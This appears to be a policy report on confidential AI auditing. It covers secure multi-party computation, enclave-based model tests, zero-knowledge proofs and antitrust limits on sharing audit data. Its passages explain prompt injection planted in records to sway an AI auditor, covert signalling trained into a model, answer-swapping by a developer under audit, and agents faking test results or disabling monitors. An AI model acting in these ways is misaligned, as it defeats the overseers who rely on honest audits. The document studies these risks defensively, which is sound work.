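An auditor that publishes only "between 50 and 100 incidents" has usually collected each company's exact count first, so a thief could still steal the counts or a careless employee could leak them. Cryptography can add up the counts without anyone collecting them, and employers in Boston have used it for about a decade. For model weights, which are harder to protect, the closest equivalent is a sealed computer that runs the auditor's tests on the company's model, hiding the weights from the auditor and the tests from the company. The published trials described below used small models.

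### Adding up numbers that nobody reveals

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. The simplest method for totals is additive secret sharing. Each company splits its figure into random pieces, keeps one and sends the others to the other companies. A single piece reveals nothing about the figure, but all the companies' pieces add up to the total.

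In an example with three of the companies, Arden has 40 incidents, Brook has 25 and Calder has 10. They agree to do all their arithmetic modulo 1000, which means keeping only the last three digits of any sum, so 999 + 1 gives 000.

Arden picks two random numbers between 0 and 999, say 712 and 305. It then works out the third number that brings the sum to 40 modulo 1,000. That number is 23, because 712 + 305 + 23 = 1,040. Arden keeps 712, sends 305 to Brook and sends 23 to Calder. Brook and Calder split their own figures in the same way.

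| | Arden holds | Brook holds | Calder holds | Sum, modulo 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of Arden's 40 | 712 | 305 | 23 | 40 |
| Pieces of Brook's 25 | 118 | 640 | 267 | 25 |
| Pieces of Calder's 10 | 951 | 406 | 653 | 10 |
| Sum of the column, modulo 1000 | 781 | 351 | 943 | 75 |

Each company adds up the three pieces it holds and announces the result. The announced numbers, 781, 351 and 943, add up to 2,075, and the last three digits give the correct total of 75.

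Brook has seen only one of the three pieces of Arden's figure, the 305. Arden's count could still be anything from 0 to 999, because each possible count fits some pair of values for the other two pieces. Brook learns nothing from the announced sums beyond the total. The companies must choose a modulus larger than any possible total, since with a modulus of 1,000, a total of 1,075 incidents would also come out as 75.

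### Pay in Boston and cyber losses at MIT

The Boston Women's Workforce Council, which works with the mayor's office, measures pay gaps every two years from payroll data that employers volunteer. Its system uses two intermediaries so that employers don't have to exchange pieces of data with each other. As Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close, Wage Gaps* explains, each employer adds huge random numbers to its pay totals, then sends the disguised totals to the university and the random numbers to an independent third party. The third party gives the university only the sum of the random numbers, which the university subtracts from the sum of the disguised totals to get the combined pay totals. Neither intermediary can work out an employer's pay totals on its own, but the two could do so by combining their data.

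The council's first report of this kind covered 112,600 employees and found that women earned 77 cents for every dollar men earned, according to Boston University's *Tackling the Wage Gap with Code*. The 2025 round covered 125,000 employee records from 101 organisations, about 11 per cent of the area's employees. Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026) puts that round's gap at 12 cents, down from 21 in 2023. With performance pay included, the gap was 18 cents, down from 30.

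Part of the improvement came from a fall in men's pay. Neha Gondal, the sociologist who analysed the data with the council's staff, said the data did not show why men's pay fell. An auditor with only an encrypted total would have a similar problem if incidents suddenly halved, because it could not open Arden's logs to see whether the agents had improved or the monitor had broken.

MIT's SCRAM platform (Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement) is closer to what an AI consortium needs, because it collects data on incidents that companies would rather hide. In its first run, in 2020, seven large companies averaging 50,000 employees contributed data on 50 security incidents, according to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*. The companies encrypted their figures so that a central server could add them up without decrypting them. Nobody could read the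 result until every company had applied its own decryption key, as Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* explains.

In the results, the failures with the largest total losses, each above $1 million, were failures to stop malware, communication through unauthorised ports (network entry points that should have been closed) and poor management of security logs. Companies could use this to decide where to spend money. Help Net Security reported that many other firms had been interested in joining but wanted to see the first results before contributing their own data.

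A later run covered 25 firms in one industry. *Mind the Gap* (Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues, 2024) describes how each firm rated itself on 22 security measures and reported its losses between January 2021 and June 2023. The firms got back the group averages and a spreadsheet in which each could privately compare itself with the others. This could replace part of an auditor's private report. For example, Dunne could learn that its monitoring was far below average without revealing its 25 per cent to anyone, including the auditor.

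### What encryption can't check

Systems like these add up whatever the companies enter. *Reduce to the Max* (2011), a paper on pooling network statistics, states the usual assumption that participants may try to work out one another's figures but will not supply incorrect data.

Honest participants also make mistakes. In SCRAM's first run, one firm formatted its data wrongly, which harmed the analysis, according to *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (Trocoso-Pastoriza, Mermoud and colleagues, 2022). Software now checks each SCRAM file before upload, but the researchers cannot clean the data in the usual way because they never see individual entries.

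A correctly formatted answer can also be wrong. Every company in the first run said it had blocked unauthorised ports, yet attacks through such ports were among the most expensive. An inspector could have tested the ports. In the invented audit, Calder would have entered its monitoring coverage as 90 per cent, the computation would have included that figure in the average, and no one would have noticed the missing cluster.

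A participant gains something by lying. If Calder enters 30 incidents instead of 10, the published total is 95. Calder can subtract its false 30 to learn that Arden and Brook had 65 between them, while they get a wrong total.

The best remedy is probably for the auditor to inspect each company's logs first and digitally sign the correct figure. The computation would then accept only signed figures. If a separate team worked at each company, nobody at the auditor would need to hold all four counts. But each team would still have to read its company's logs, which contain far more secrets than a single number. A consortium that used secure computation to add up the figures would therefore still need people to check them.

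The answer itself also leaks as much as any other published total would. The 25 firms in SCRAM's later run had only four incidents, at three firms, with total losses of $580,000. The results also showed that two of those firms had lost between $50,000 and $500,000 each, and the third between $5,000 and $50,000. To estimate the largest loss for their risk model, Reynolds and colleagues subtracted what they knew about the other losses from the total and settled on $450,000.

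One of the three firms could infer more than that. If the firm with the second-largest loss had lost $100,000, it would know that the other two had together lost $480,000. The smallest loss was between $5,000 and $50,000, so the firm could work out, without breaking any encryption, that the largest was between $430,000 and $475,000. The SCRAM team had said after the first run that a larger sample would reduce the chance of leaking the size of a single incident, but an AI consortium can't recruit a larger sample.

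The companies can program the computation to release only a broad range, or nothing if the total fails a disclosure rule. This takes more work than simple addition because the system has to compare encrypted numbers. Troncoso-Pastoriza and colleagues note that the amount of communication usually limits secure multi-party computation to three or four parties, which is about the size of the consortium.

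### Three places to test a secret model

Running a large model takes far more arithmetic than adding four counts, and doing it under encryption is much slower than running the model normally. Auditors therefore test models in other ways.

| Where the test runs | Who can read the weights | What the company can learn about the tests | What the auditor has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the company's servers, through an API (an interface for programs) | The company | Every question, if it keeps logs | That the right model gave the answers |
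| On the company's premises | The company | Anything it can observe on its own machines | That the machines run the tests properly |
| In a secure enclave | The company has its own copy, but the auditor cannot read the one in the enclave | Only what the agreed program releases | That the hardware is sound and the company uses the same model elsewhere |

API access is the easiest to arrange and suits tests that the auditor doesn't mind the company seeing. On-site work gives the auditor much deeper access, including to hidden layers and training data, without moving the weights. But if the company owns the machine, it can usually copy the auditor's questions.

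A secure enclave is a part of a computer whose memory the hardware isolates and encrypts, so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read it. The auditor and the company can both put secrets into it, but first they need evidence that it is a real enclave running the agreed program. Remote attestation provides that evidence. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that would work for Arden roughly as follows.

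1. The enclave starts up from a program that Arden and the auditor have both approved. The hardware computes a hash of the program and its firmware, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters a single character.
2. The program creates a new pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the enclave has the secret key that decrypts it.
3. The hardware signs the fingerprint and the public key together, using a signing key that should never leave the chip.
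4. Arden and the auditor each compare the fingerprint with that of the approved program and check the signature with the hardware vendor. If either check fails, they send nothing.
5. Arden encrypts its weights so that only this enclave can open them. The auditor does the same with its test questions and scoring code.
6. The enclave takes fingerprints of the weights, questions and code, runs the tests and releases one overall result. It also releases a signed statement that ties the result to all three fingerprints.

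The auditor can publish the signed statement without revealing the weights or the questions. If Arden later disputes the score, anyone can check which files produced it.

The fingerprint doesn't prove that Arden uses this model for anything. Arden could submit a well-behaved version and run its own agents on another. Schnabl and colleagues would solve this by also running the deployed model in an enclave, which would send each user a signed statement that the audited model had produced the reply. Doing that for all of a developer's internal agents would take a lot of work. It would take less work for an auditor on site to fingerprint the model files on Arden's servers and compare the results with the audited model's fingerprint.

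Hiding the auditor's code from Arden creates another risk, because the code could copy part of the weights into the result it reports. The enclave's program therefore has to limit the output, for example to one score. Arden could also insist on reading the code while the questions stay hidden.

### Trials with stand-ins and small models

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes two relevant pilots involving OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software.

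The first was in 2023 with the video platform Dailymotion. It was part of the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, online companies and civil society groups that fights extremist content. Outside researchers tested whether Dailymotion's recommendation algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos. They got invented data for writing and testing their code. Dailymotion then read the code, approved it and let it run on the real records, and the researchers saw only the answer. They found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

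This pilot used real company data but no enclave. Dailymotion chose which records to upload and could have refused the question. The arrangement protects the company well but gives outsiders little protection against a company that wants to hide something.

The second pilot used an enclave to test a language model. Anthropic supplied the model, and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, supplied questions about biology. Anthropic could read the institute's code but not its questions. The enclave produced certificates showing that it had run only the code both parties had approved. Once the files were in place, the test took less than two hours.

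The trial used public stand-ins for both files: GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and a set of biology questions. It is good evidence that a government body and an AI company can agree on the procedure and carry it out, but much weaker evidence that the method would work for a frontier model, which is far larger and would be worth a great deal to a thief. Beers and Toner think the basic research problems are solved, though they expect scaling up to take significant engineering. They conclude that companies can no longer treat privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive reasons to refuse outside research. That seems right for some records of how a system behaves, but premature for the weights of the largest models.

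Schnabl and colleagues measured the costs more closely with Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters. They ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests in an enclave rented from Amazon and compared the enclave with ordinary machines.

| | Enclave on standard processors | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
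| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave more than doubled the cost compared with the same number of cores outside it. Most of the rest of the gap comes from the lack of a GPU, the kind of chip that normally runs AI models. Together these made the enclave about 48 times as expensive as the GPU. (The paper's text says 21.7 times, but that matches the run on standard processors without an enclave.)

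An evaluation of 10 million tokens would cost about $580 in this enclave and $12 on the GPU. An AI company could easily afford the enclave. Time is a bigger problem, because one enclave would need about 63 days and the GPU about 14 hours. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in enclave features could reduce the overhead to as little as five times, but they have not built that version.

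The full model did not fit in the enclave's memory, so the experiment used a compressed version that stored each weight less precisely. The compression probably explains part of the model's lower accuracy. An enclave can certify that it made the compressed model from the original, but not that the two behave alike. If compression removed a dangerous ability, the audit would miss it. Larger models would have the same problem even on GPUs. When the paper was written, the enclave features on Nvidia's H100 chips did not work across several GPUs at once, and a frontier model doesn't fit on a single GPU.

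### Breaking the enclave, or learning from its answers

An enclave is only as trustworthy as its hardware. In 2022, Trocoso-Pastoriza and colleagues wrote that people kept finding new flaws in the most widely used enclaves, particularly Intel's, and that hardware is slower and more expensive to fix than software.

In 2025, academic researchers published attacks that require physical access to the server. The attacker puts a small device, built from cheap parts, between the processor and its memory, then watches or redirects the encrypted data passing between them. In some of these attacks, the researchers also recovered signing keys, which would let an attacker make an ordinary computer look like a genuine enclave. Arden might then send its weights to a machine where anyone could read them.

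Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to withstand attacks of this kind. That is fair, since the products are sold mainly to protect customers from a cloud provider's software and staff, but it doesn't help a consortium much. Whoever has the enclave in their building has the physical access needed for an attack. Arden could use that access to attack the auditor's questions or fake the results, and the auditor could use it to attack the weights.

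A consortium could put the enclave in a guarded data centre that neither side controls. Both sides would then rely on guards and locks as well as encryption, but neither side alone could easily tamper with the machine. Another option, mentioned by Schnabl and colleagues, is to run the audit on several vendors' enclaves, so that if one gives false results, the others will expose it. But every enclave needs a copy of the weights, so a thief has to break only the weakest one.

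Even when the weights stay on the company's own servers, a rival or an auditor can infer parts of the model from its answers through an API. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed this on commercial models in 2024, using a property of the last step in a language model's computation.

In that step, the model multiplies a list of *d* internal numbers by a fixed table of weights to get a score for each word in its vocabulary. Even if the vocabulary has 100,000 words, every list of scores is a mixture of the same *d* patterns. Someone who collects enough lists can count how many are independent, meaning that none is a mixture of the others. The count stops rising at *d*, which is the model's internal width and part of its architecture.

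Carlini and colleagues found widths of 1,024 and 2,048 for two older OpenAI models and recovered each model's entire last layer, up to a mathematical transformation, for less than $20. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response.

The last layer is a small part of a model and isn't enough to run it. A company that wants to hide its architecture from an auditor can round the word probabilities, limit the number of queries or return only the most likely words, but each can also weaken the audit. An enclave that releases only a final score avoids this trade-off, because the auditor's code can use the probabilities without the auditor seeing them.

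### Proof without trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. An AI company first publishes a commitment, a string of characters that commits the company to one set of weights without disclosing them. It can then prove that a particular answer came from running those weights on a particular question. The auditor checks the proof with ordinary software and doesn't have to trust a chip maker.

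A company could also prove that the committed model got a certain score on a known test. But such a proof can't show that the test was good, that the model is safe, or that the company's agents run on the same weights. It also doesn't hide the auditor's questions from the company, which needs them to compute the answers.

The main obstacle is speed. Schnabl and colleagues describe the method as orders of magnitude slower than theirs. A 2024 paper on a system called zkLLM reported that it could prove a run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, proofs for 1,000 answers would take one machine more than ten days, and frontier models are much larger.

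An auditor could, however, ask for proofs of only some answers. Suppose it suspects that Arden is swapping answers, like the simulated developer in the experiments by Goyal and colleagues. Arden could commit to its weights, answer all 1,000 questions and then prove 20 answers that the auditor picks at random. If Arden had swapped a tenth of the answers, the chance that all 20 were genuine would be 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent, so the auditor would catch the cheating about 88 per cent of the time. The 20 proofs would take five hours of computing. Checking a random sample may be the most practical use of zero-knowledge proofs in an audit, once researchers can run them on models of the right size.

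### An AI auditor in a sealed box

The methods so far handle numbers and test scores, but much of the evidence about safety is in written records, such as incident reports, chat messages and decisions to release a model. A more recent proposal is to have an AI model read those records inside a secure enclave and answer an agreed question. The enclave would delete everything except the answer.

Calder and the auditor might agree on the question "Did the monitor cover every computing cluster that ran agents last quarter?" They would both sign a plan that specified the records, the exact instructions to the model and the permitted answers, yes or no. Remote attestation would show that the enclave was running this plan. Calder would then encrypt its records and send them to the enclave, and the auditor would receive only the yes or no answer.

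The limit on the output is the best part of the design. A yes or no carries at most one bit of information, so even if somebody corrupted the model completely, weekly answers could leak at most 52 bits a year, about enough to spell an eleven-letter word. A human auditor who read the same records could leak far more.

Developers have released open-source code that runs example plans in a real enclave, but they describe it as a basic prototype. The proposal has several problems.

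Calder could hide instructions to the model in its records, such as a sentence telling it to answer yes. Both sides need to inspect the model, so the proposal uses one whose weights are public. Calder can therefore test sentences on its own copy until one works. A model with secret weights would be harder to trick, but its maker could have trained it to send hidden signals, such as a false alarm whenever a company used a certain training method. An appeal would clear Calder, but the maker would already have learned that Calder used the method. One suggested fix is a panel of models from different makers, with the enclave releasing only the majority's answer.

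The model will also make mistakes. The proposal lets a company appeal by sending the enclave more evidence, which the model reads under rules the two sides have already agreed on. A company could abuse this by making small changes to its evidence until an appeal succeeds, so the enclave would keep a public record of every failed appeal.

The hardest problem is making sure the records are complete. If Calder leaves out the second cluster's logs, the model will answer yes, and that answer will be accurate only for the records it received. The enclave could collect data directly from Calder's systems instead of relying on a file from Calder, but somebody has to check that its connections reach all of them. The proposal therefore has a human auditor with broad access set up the questions and return periodically to check the connections and look for new problems.

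Used this way, a sealed box could reduce how often people read confidential records, especially for questions the auditor repeats every week. It would be a poor replacement for the first investigation, because under a plan that allows only one question, the auditor could not have followed the lead that exposed Calder's missing cluster.

### What a consortium could use now

These methods are at very different stages.

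| Method | Stage | Evidence so far | What an AI consortium still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure totals | In regular use | 101 organisations in Boston's 2025 pay study; SCRAM runs with up to 25 firms | Checked inputs and rules on what to publish |
| Running outsiders' approved code on company data | Pilot with real data | Dailymotion's recommendations | A check that the data are complete |
| Testing a model in an enclave | Trials and prototypes | GPT-2 and an 8-billion-parameter model | Enclaves large enough for frontier models, in a place neither side controls |
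| Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answers | Research prototypes | A 13-billion-parameter model | Much faster proofs |
| An AI auditor in a sealed box | Proposal with demonstration code | Example plans | Protection against planted instructions and missing records |

A consortium doesn't need to wait for the methods in the later rows to run ordinary safety tests, because the companies can keep their weights on their own servers and give the auditor API access or a desk on site. Enclaves would add the most when the test questions are as sensitive as the model. A government that wants to test a model's knowledge of biological weapons may be unwilling to show the company its questions, and the company won't hand over its weights. Without an enclave, one of them has to share what it wants to protect, or the test doesn't happen.

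## Does competition law let rivals share information through an auditor?

Even without leaks, an audit gives competitors some information about each other by design, because each company learns how it compares with the group. Competition law (antitrust law in the US) restricts such exchanges, but an audit consortium could probably operate within it. A company may show its secrets to an independent examiner, and the legal risk begins when those secrets reach a rival. Publishing a range such as "between 50 and 100 incidents" carries very little risk, while a private report telling Brook when Arden planned to launch its next model would carry a great deal.

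### When swapping information breaks the law

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American law on dealings between competitors, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that fix prices break it automatically, but courts judge most exchanges of information under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Companies can break the law by agreeing to exchange information, even if they never agree on a price, if the exchange weakens competition.

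In a case the Supreme Court decided in 1969, eighteen makers of cardboard boxes had told one another on request what they last charged a customer. Together they supplied about 90 per cent of the boxes shipped from plants in the southeastern United States. They had not promised to charge the same prices, but a seller who knew a rival's last price only had to match it. The court found the exchange unlawful because it tended to keep prices uniform.

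Most safety data is less dangerous to competition. Brook can't learn what Arden will charge from a list of ways AI agents faked their test results, and the list may help Brook build a safer product. But some safety data reveals business plans. If Arden books tests of a new model for March, Brook can expect a launch in the spring. Brook can also get some idea of Arden's computing capacity from the volume of agent activity in its monitoring logs, and of its research direction from the tasks on which its agents misbehaved. If Brook learns that Arden won't release anything new until autumn, it has less reason to hurry or cut its prices.

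Companies can also compete on safety. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler over diesel exhaust cleaning, in a case that did not involve prices. The three carmakers had technology that could clean exhaust better than the law required, and they assured one another that none would use it fully. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel.

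An AI consortium could end up doing something similar. Suppose Arden, whose monitor covers 96 per cent of its agents' work, sees that the group average is 70 per cent and decides to spend less on monitoring. That is disappointing but lawful if Arden decides alone, but if the four companies agree that 70 per cent is enough, they have a legal problem like the carmakers'.

### A safety zone that four companies couldn't enter

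For about thirty years, American lawyers judged information exchanges through a third party by a checklist from statements on health care that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in the 1990s. The agencies said they would not challenge hospitals for surveying one another's prices and wages, barring extraordinary circumstances, if the survey met certain conditions. Companies in other industries used the same conditions as a guide.

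| Condition | Would the audit's total of 80 incidents meet it? |
|---|---|
| A third party manages the collection | Yes |
| The data are more than three months old | Yes, if the auditor waits |
| At least five companies contribute to each figure | No, there are only four |
| No company supplies more than 25 per cent of any figure | No, Arden supplies 50 per cent and Brook 31 |
| Recipients can't identify any one company's data | Doubtful, because rivals can subtract their own figures |

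Four companies can meet the 25 per cent limit only if each contributes exactly a quarter. A fifth member would satisfy the minimum count, but if it had 5 incidents, Arden would still supply 47 per cent of the total. Companies whose exchange fell outside the zone lost its assurance and had to rely on the rule of reason, under which the exchange could still be legal.

The Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023, and the FTC followed in July. A department official argued that modern software had made old and pooled data more useful to competitors. In December 2024, both agencies also withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which contained what the law firm Pillsbury calls "antitrust safety zones".

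Neither withdrawal changed the law, but companies now have less guidance. In a February 2026 request for public comments, the FTC and DOJ (2026) acknowledged that the 2024 withdrawal had left industry without guidance. The FTC's notice lists information and data sharing among the possible topics. The agencies were still working on new guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and no replacement appears to have been published by late November.

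A consortium will first have to satisfy the companies' own lawyers. Just Security reports that staff at leading developers often cite those lawyers' antitrust worries as a central reason they don't cooperate more on security. An auditor may ease the worry, because engineers at rival companies never have to speak to one another, but sharing information through an intermediary can still raise antitrust concerns. The most important recent American case on information exchange was about an intermediary.

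### Agri Stats

Agri Stats, a company in Indiana, collected private data on prices, output and costs directly from the accounting systems of chicken, pork and turkey processors. It standardised the data and shared them with the processors in detailed reports and at meetings, as Mondaq's *DOJ Proposes Antitrust Settlement With Data Consultant* explains. Restaurants and grocery stores couldn't get the reports. The Justice Department sued Agri Stats in September 2023, and six states joined the suit. The department said the participating processors made more than 90 per cent of the country's chicken and turkey sales and 80 per cent of its pork sales.

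The reports left out the processors' names, but the government said the data were detailed enough for processors to identify one another. Agri Stats reported production, cost and labour figures for individual companies and even plants. A rival could recognise a plant from its size, as with the coded chip factories in the Berkeley study. The government also alleged that Agri Stats went beyond measuring the processors and advised them to raise prices and cut supply.

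Agri Stats compared its reports to ordinary industry benchmarking, which can make companies more efficient. According to WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026), the company argued that the reports disclosed no actual prices or production volumes, and that the government had no empirical evidence of higher prices or lower output across the market. In February 2026 the judge refused to end the case before trial (Koenig, *Agri Stats To Face DOJ In May Info-Sharing Antitrust Trial*, 2026). The case would have been the first federal enforcement trial about information exchange in decades, but the two sides settled on 7 May, days before the trial was due to start.

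Agri Stats admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to stop issuing its sales reports in their existing form and to stop reporting production, cost and labour data for single companies or plants. It can't rank contributors, identify them, or use "flags" that show how many contributed to a figure. Its data must be at least 45 days old on average, or 90 days if they reflect decisions about production. It must also sell its reports to meat buyers in the United States, and a court-appointed monitor will supervise it for seven years. The court gave final approval in September (Clough, 2026, *DOJ Gets Final OK For Agri Stats Antitrust Settlement*).

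Some critics think the government conceded too much. The antitrust lawyer Basel Musharbash said that the deal legalises price-fixing as long as big retailers can see the data too. He has a point, because sellers can still use a report to coordinate even if buyers can read it. Common Dreams' *'Stinks of Rotting Meat'* adds that an Agri Stats subsidiary may continue its price reports in substantially the same form.

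The case settled, so no court decided whether the exchange was unlawful. The terms bind only Agri Stats, but they are probably the best recent evidence of what the Justice Department will accept from an intermediary in a concentrated industry. An AI auditor that publishes broad ranges and keeps individual figures private would meet most of these terms.

A comment by Omeed Assefi, who then ran the department's antitrust division, poses more of a problem for a consortium. He called it "a significant red flag" when companies share with their closest competitors information they consider too sensitive for the wider market. A private report to Calder does not fit that description if it covers only Calder, but it might if it also compares Calder with its rivals using unpublished figures.

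Private lawsuits can cost defendants more than government lawsuits. Agri Stats paid the states $350,000. Settlements in a pork case filed in 2018 have reached $180 million (Neeley, *DOJ Settles Agri Stats Antitrust Case*, 2026). In November 2026, a judge approved about $90 million in settlements involving six turkey producers (PYMNTS, *Turkey Buyers Secure Final Approval of $90M Price-Fixing Settlements*, 2026).

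### Europe can act against the go-between

European authorities don't have to prove a formal agreement between competitors. They can also act against a "concerted practice", in which competitors knowingly replace the risks of competition with cooperation. Exchanging information can be enough (Mayer Brown, *Antitrust At Scale*, 2026). Britain's competition authority opened an inquiry in February 2026 into whether hotel chains had shared information through a common data provider.

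The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors list kinds of information whose exchange the Commission may treat as unlawful without proof of harm. These include future prices, production capacity, commercial strategy and future product features that matter to customers. An AI company's launch plans and computing capacity could easily be on this list, but most incident records would not.

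The guidelines also cover information shared through a third party such as a trade association, consultant or software supplier. A company that supplied information can be liable if it agreed that the third party would pass it to competitors, or if it could reasonably have foreseen this and accepted the risk. Arden would therefore want a contract specifying exactly what the auditor may tell the other companies. If the auditor broke the contract in a way that Arden couldn't have foreseen, Arden would have a good defence.

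The third party can be liable too. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, organised meetings and collected sales data for plastic-additive makers that were fixing prices. It didn't sell additives, but the European Commission fined it €348,000 in 2009, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2015. An honest safety auditor's role is very different, but it could risk liability if its clients began using its meetings to discuss product launches.

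The guidelines are less strict about genuinely aggregated data, from which competitors can't easily recognise individual companies. They don't set a minimum number of contributors, such as five. They also suggest that a company restrict sensitive information to a "clean team" of employees who take no part in its commercial decisions, or have an independent trustee process it. An AI auditor's role is already close to that of such a trustee.

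### Do safety audits need an exemption?

In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets private companies exchange cyber-threat indicators and defensive measures without breaking antitrust law. Arden could use the Act to warn Brook about a malicious software package, but it would hardly cover a comparison of how well the companies monitor their agents. The Act lapsed in October 2025 and Congress revived it with a short extension, so a consortium would have to check that it was still in force.

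Before that Act, the Justice Department and FTC said in a 2014 policy statement that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. In September 2026 the Justice Department was considering an update for AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. The 2014 statement is a good model for warnings about attacks but, as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out, it doesn't necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate on the pace of development, capabilities or release dates.

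In July 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a broader exemption for AI, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would let companies share information about specified risks, including theft of a model by a hostile country, help with building weapons, and AI that escapes its developer's control. It would also protect agreements to delay or limit a model's release if the companies first notified the Justice Department in writing.

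A consortium that asked whether agents could disable their monitors would probably fit within the first part, because the bill's list of risks includes AI that substantially reduces a developer's or auditor's ability to oversee it. An audit of whether a lending model discriminates would fall outside it. Companies still could not share prices or costs. A company that receives information must use it almost exclusively for security and have reasonable internal controls against other uses. If Brook used a safety tip from Arden's audit mainly to make its agents cheaper, it would lose its protection.

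The exemption would be a defence in court, so a company would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and for the permitted purpose. An auditor's written record of what it passed to each member would be useful evidence.

The bill's progress is unclear. Bloomberg's source said it had become part of the annual defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Gold (2026) wrote in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that lawmakers were still seeking other changes to the defence bill in November.

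Much of the opposition is to joint slowdowns rather than audits. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption broad enough to cover a coordinated slowdown (Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies would use the combination to keep smaller rivals out. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. OpenAI said the same about its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

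The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts about an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law, though many wanted official guidance. One cited a 1978 Supreme Court decision against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that cheap engineering was dangerous, but the court refused to accept the dangers of competition as a justification for the ban.

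That decision would be a serious obstacle to a joint slowdown but a much smaller one to an audit, because audited companies can still compete as hard as before. Kanter is probably right about a narrow safety audit, but he has left office, and many company lawyers would like a current official to confirm his view in writing.

### Designing the audit to lower the risk

The auditor should limit what it shares more strictly than what it reads. It may need Arden's launch schedule to judge whether a safety test came too late, but it has no reason to reveal that schedule to other members. The contract can bar the auditor from including prices, costs, customers, computing capacity or release plans in any comparative findings.

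Members should also receive comparative figures no earlier than the public and in no more detail. Calder can correct its draft report without seeing the group average, which the auditor adds on publication day. This answers Assefi's objection, and Calder has only a short wait for the average. Publication is also a better remedy here than it was for meat, because legislators can use a safety average to demand improvements.

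If the auditor waits until counts are at least three months old before publishing them, it meets one of the old safety zone's conditions and roughly matches the strictest limit in the Agri Stats settlement. The 2014 statement suggests that urgent warnings about software flaws don't have to wait.

Each company should decide alone what to do with its report. The auditor can advise all four to monitor more of their agents' work, but the companies shouldn't meet to agree on a common level of monitoring or a launch date. A private meeting of AI developers' chief executives, like INPO's, would be hard to defend.

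The consortium also needs to be careful about who can join. If governments or large customers start to expect the audit, a start-up that can't join will lose business, and Ferguson's complaint about moats will look justified. To avoid this, the consortium could publish its entry requirements and charge small developers less.

The companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. A favorable letter would reassure the companies' lawyers, though private plaintiffs could still sue. Stanley Woodward, the official who oversees the antitrust division, said in September that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting, and that none had asked for one. A request limited to a four-company safety audit would have a better chance of a favorable letter than one that also sought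 permission to slow down together.

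## What do AI laws require to be audited and published?

Competition law limits what an auditor may share with rivals, but it doesn't require any company to be audited. Among the American states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois will require independent audits, starting in 2028. California and New York require developers to publish safety documents but not to undergo an independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The European Union (EU) expects developers of the riskiest models to use outside evaluators, under a voluntary code.

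These rules apply to one company at a time. The closest they come to group findings is a yearly government summary of serious incidents.

### Illinois: an annual audit from 2028

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. Its audit rule covers "large frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies. The auditor checks whether the company complies with the act and assesses the company's internal controls for compliance (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

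Much of the act is a duty to write, publish and follow a safety framework, so the audit largely tests whether a company keeps promises it wrote itself. Suppose Calder, whose monitor missed a whole computing cluster, had promised to monitor every agent. The auditor would have to report the gap as a material deviation. If Calder had promised to monitor only "higher-risk" agents, the auditor might find that it had substantially complied. Arden could do worse in its audit than Dunne, despite monitoring far more of its agents' work, if Arden had promised more.

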